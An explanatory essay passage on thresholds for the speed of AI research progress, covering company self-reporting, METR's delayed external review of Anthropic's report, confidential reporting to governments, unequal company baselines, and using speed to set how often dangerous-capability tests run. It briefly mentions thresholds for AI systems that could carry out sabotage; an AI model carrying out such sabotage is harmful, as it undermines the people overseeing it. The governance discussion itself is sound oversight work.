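The company that has to obey a limit on research speed also holds the evidence of whether it has crossed that limit. Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the public gets most of its information about AI's risks from AI companies, which the Trump administration has encouraged to police themselves. A company may also have reasons to prefer a particular finding, since fast progress can attract investors and crossing a threshold can attract regulators.

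Outside review is a partial solution. Under Anthropic's policy, reviewers in a full external review see everything except what the company must withhold for legal reasons, and at least 200 employees see the complete report. METR's November review shows that this kind of access can correct a misleading public statement. But the review appeared 16 weeks after the date the August report covered. If Anthropic was improving at twice its old rate, it made as much progress in those 16 weeks as it would previously have made in about 32.

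Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions in METR's report but accepts them as a condition of getting it at all, and he suggests that Congress demand the full version. Chan and colleagues propose that companies report confidentially to governments, which could then publish industry-wide totals. Either approach would let someone outside the company check the evidence without giving it to competitors, though officials would need enough expertise to interpret it.

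A threshold that uses each company's own past can also treat companies unequally. Suppose one company's capability index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 20, while a competitor's annual gain has gone from 15 to 25. Only the first company has doubled its rate of progress, even though its competitor is now progressing faster. A common baseline for the industry would fix this, and OpenAI has called for shared measurements, but companies would first have to agree on an index.

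The most basic objection to a speed threshold is that fast progress isn't necessarily dangerous. METR thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by July 15, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models was low then. Steady progress will also eventually produce a dangerous model without any acceleration. Anthropic has separate thresholds for help with chemical and biological weapons and for AI systems that could carry out sabotage, so it doesn't rely on speed to catch those dangers. A speed threshold is more useful for deciding how often to check the other thresholds. If a company normally tests its models for dangerous abilities every six months and its rate of progress doubles, it has to test every three months to keep the same amount of progress between tests.
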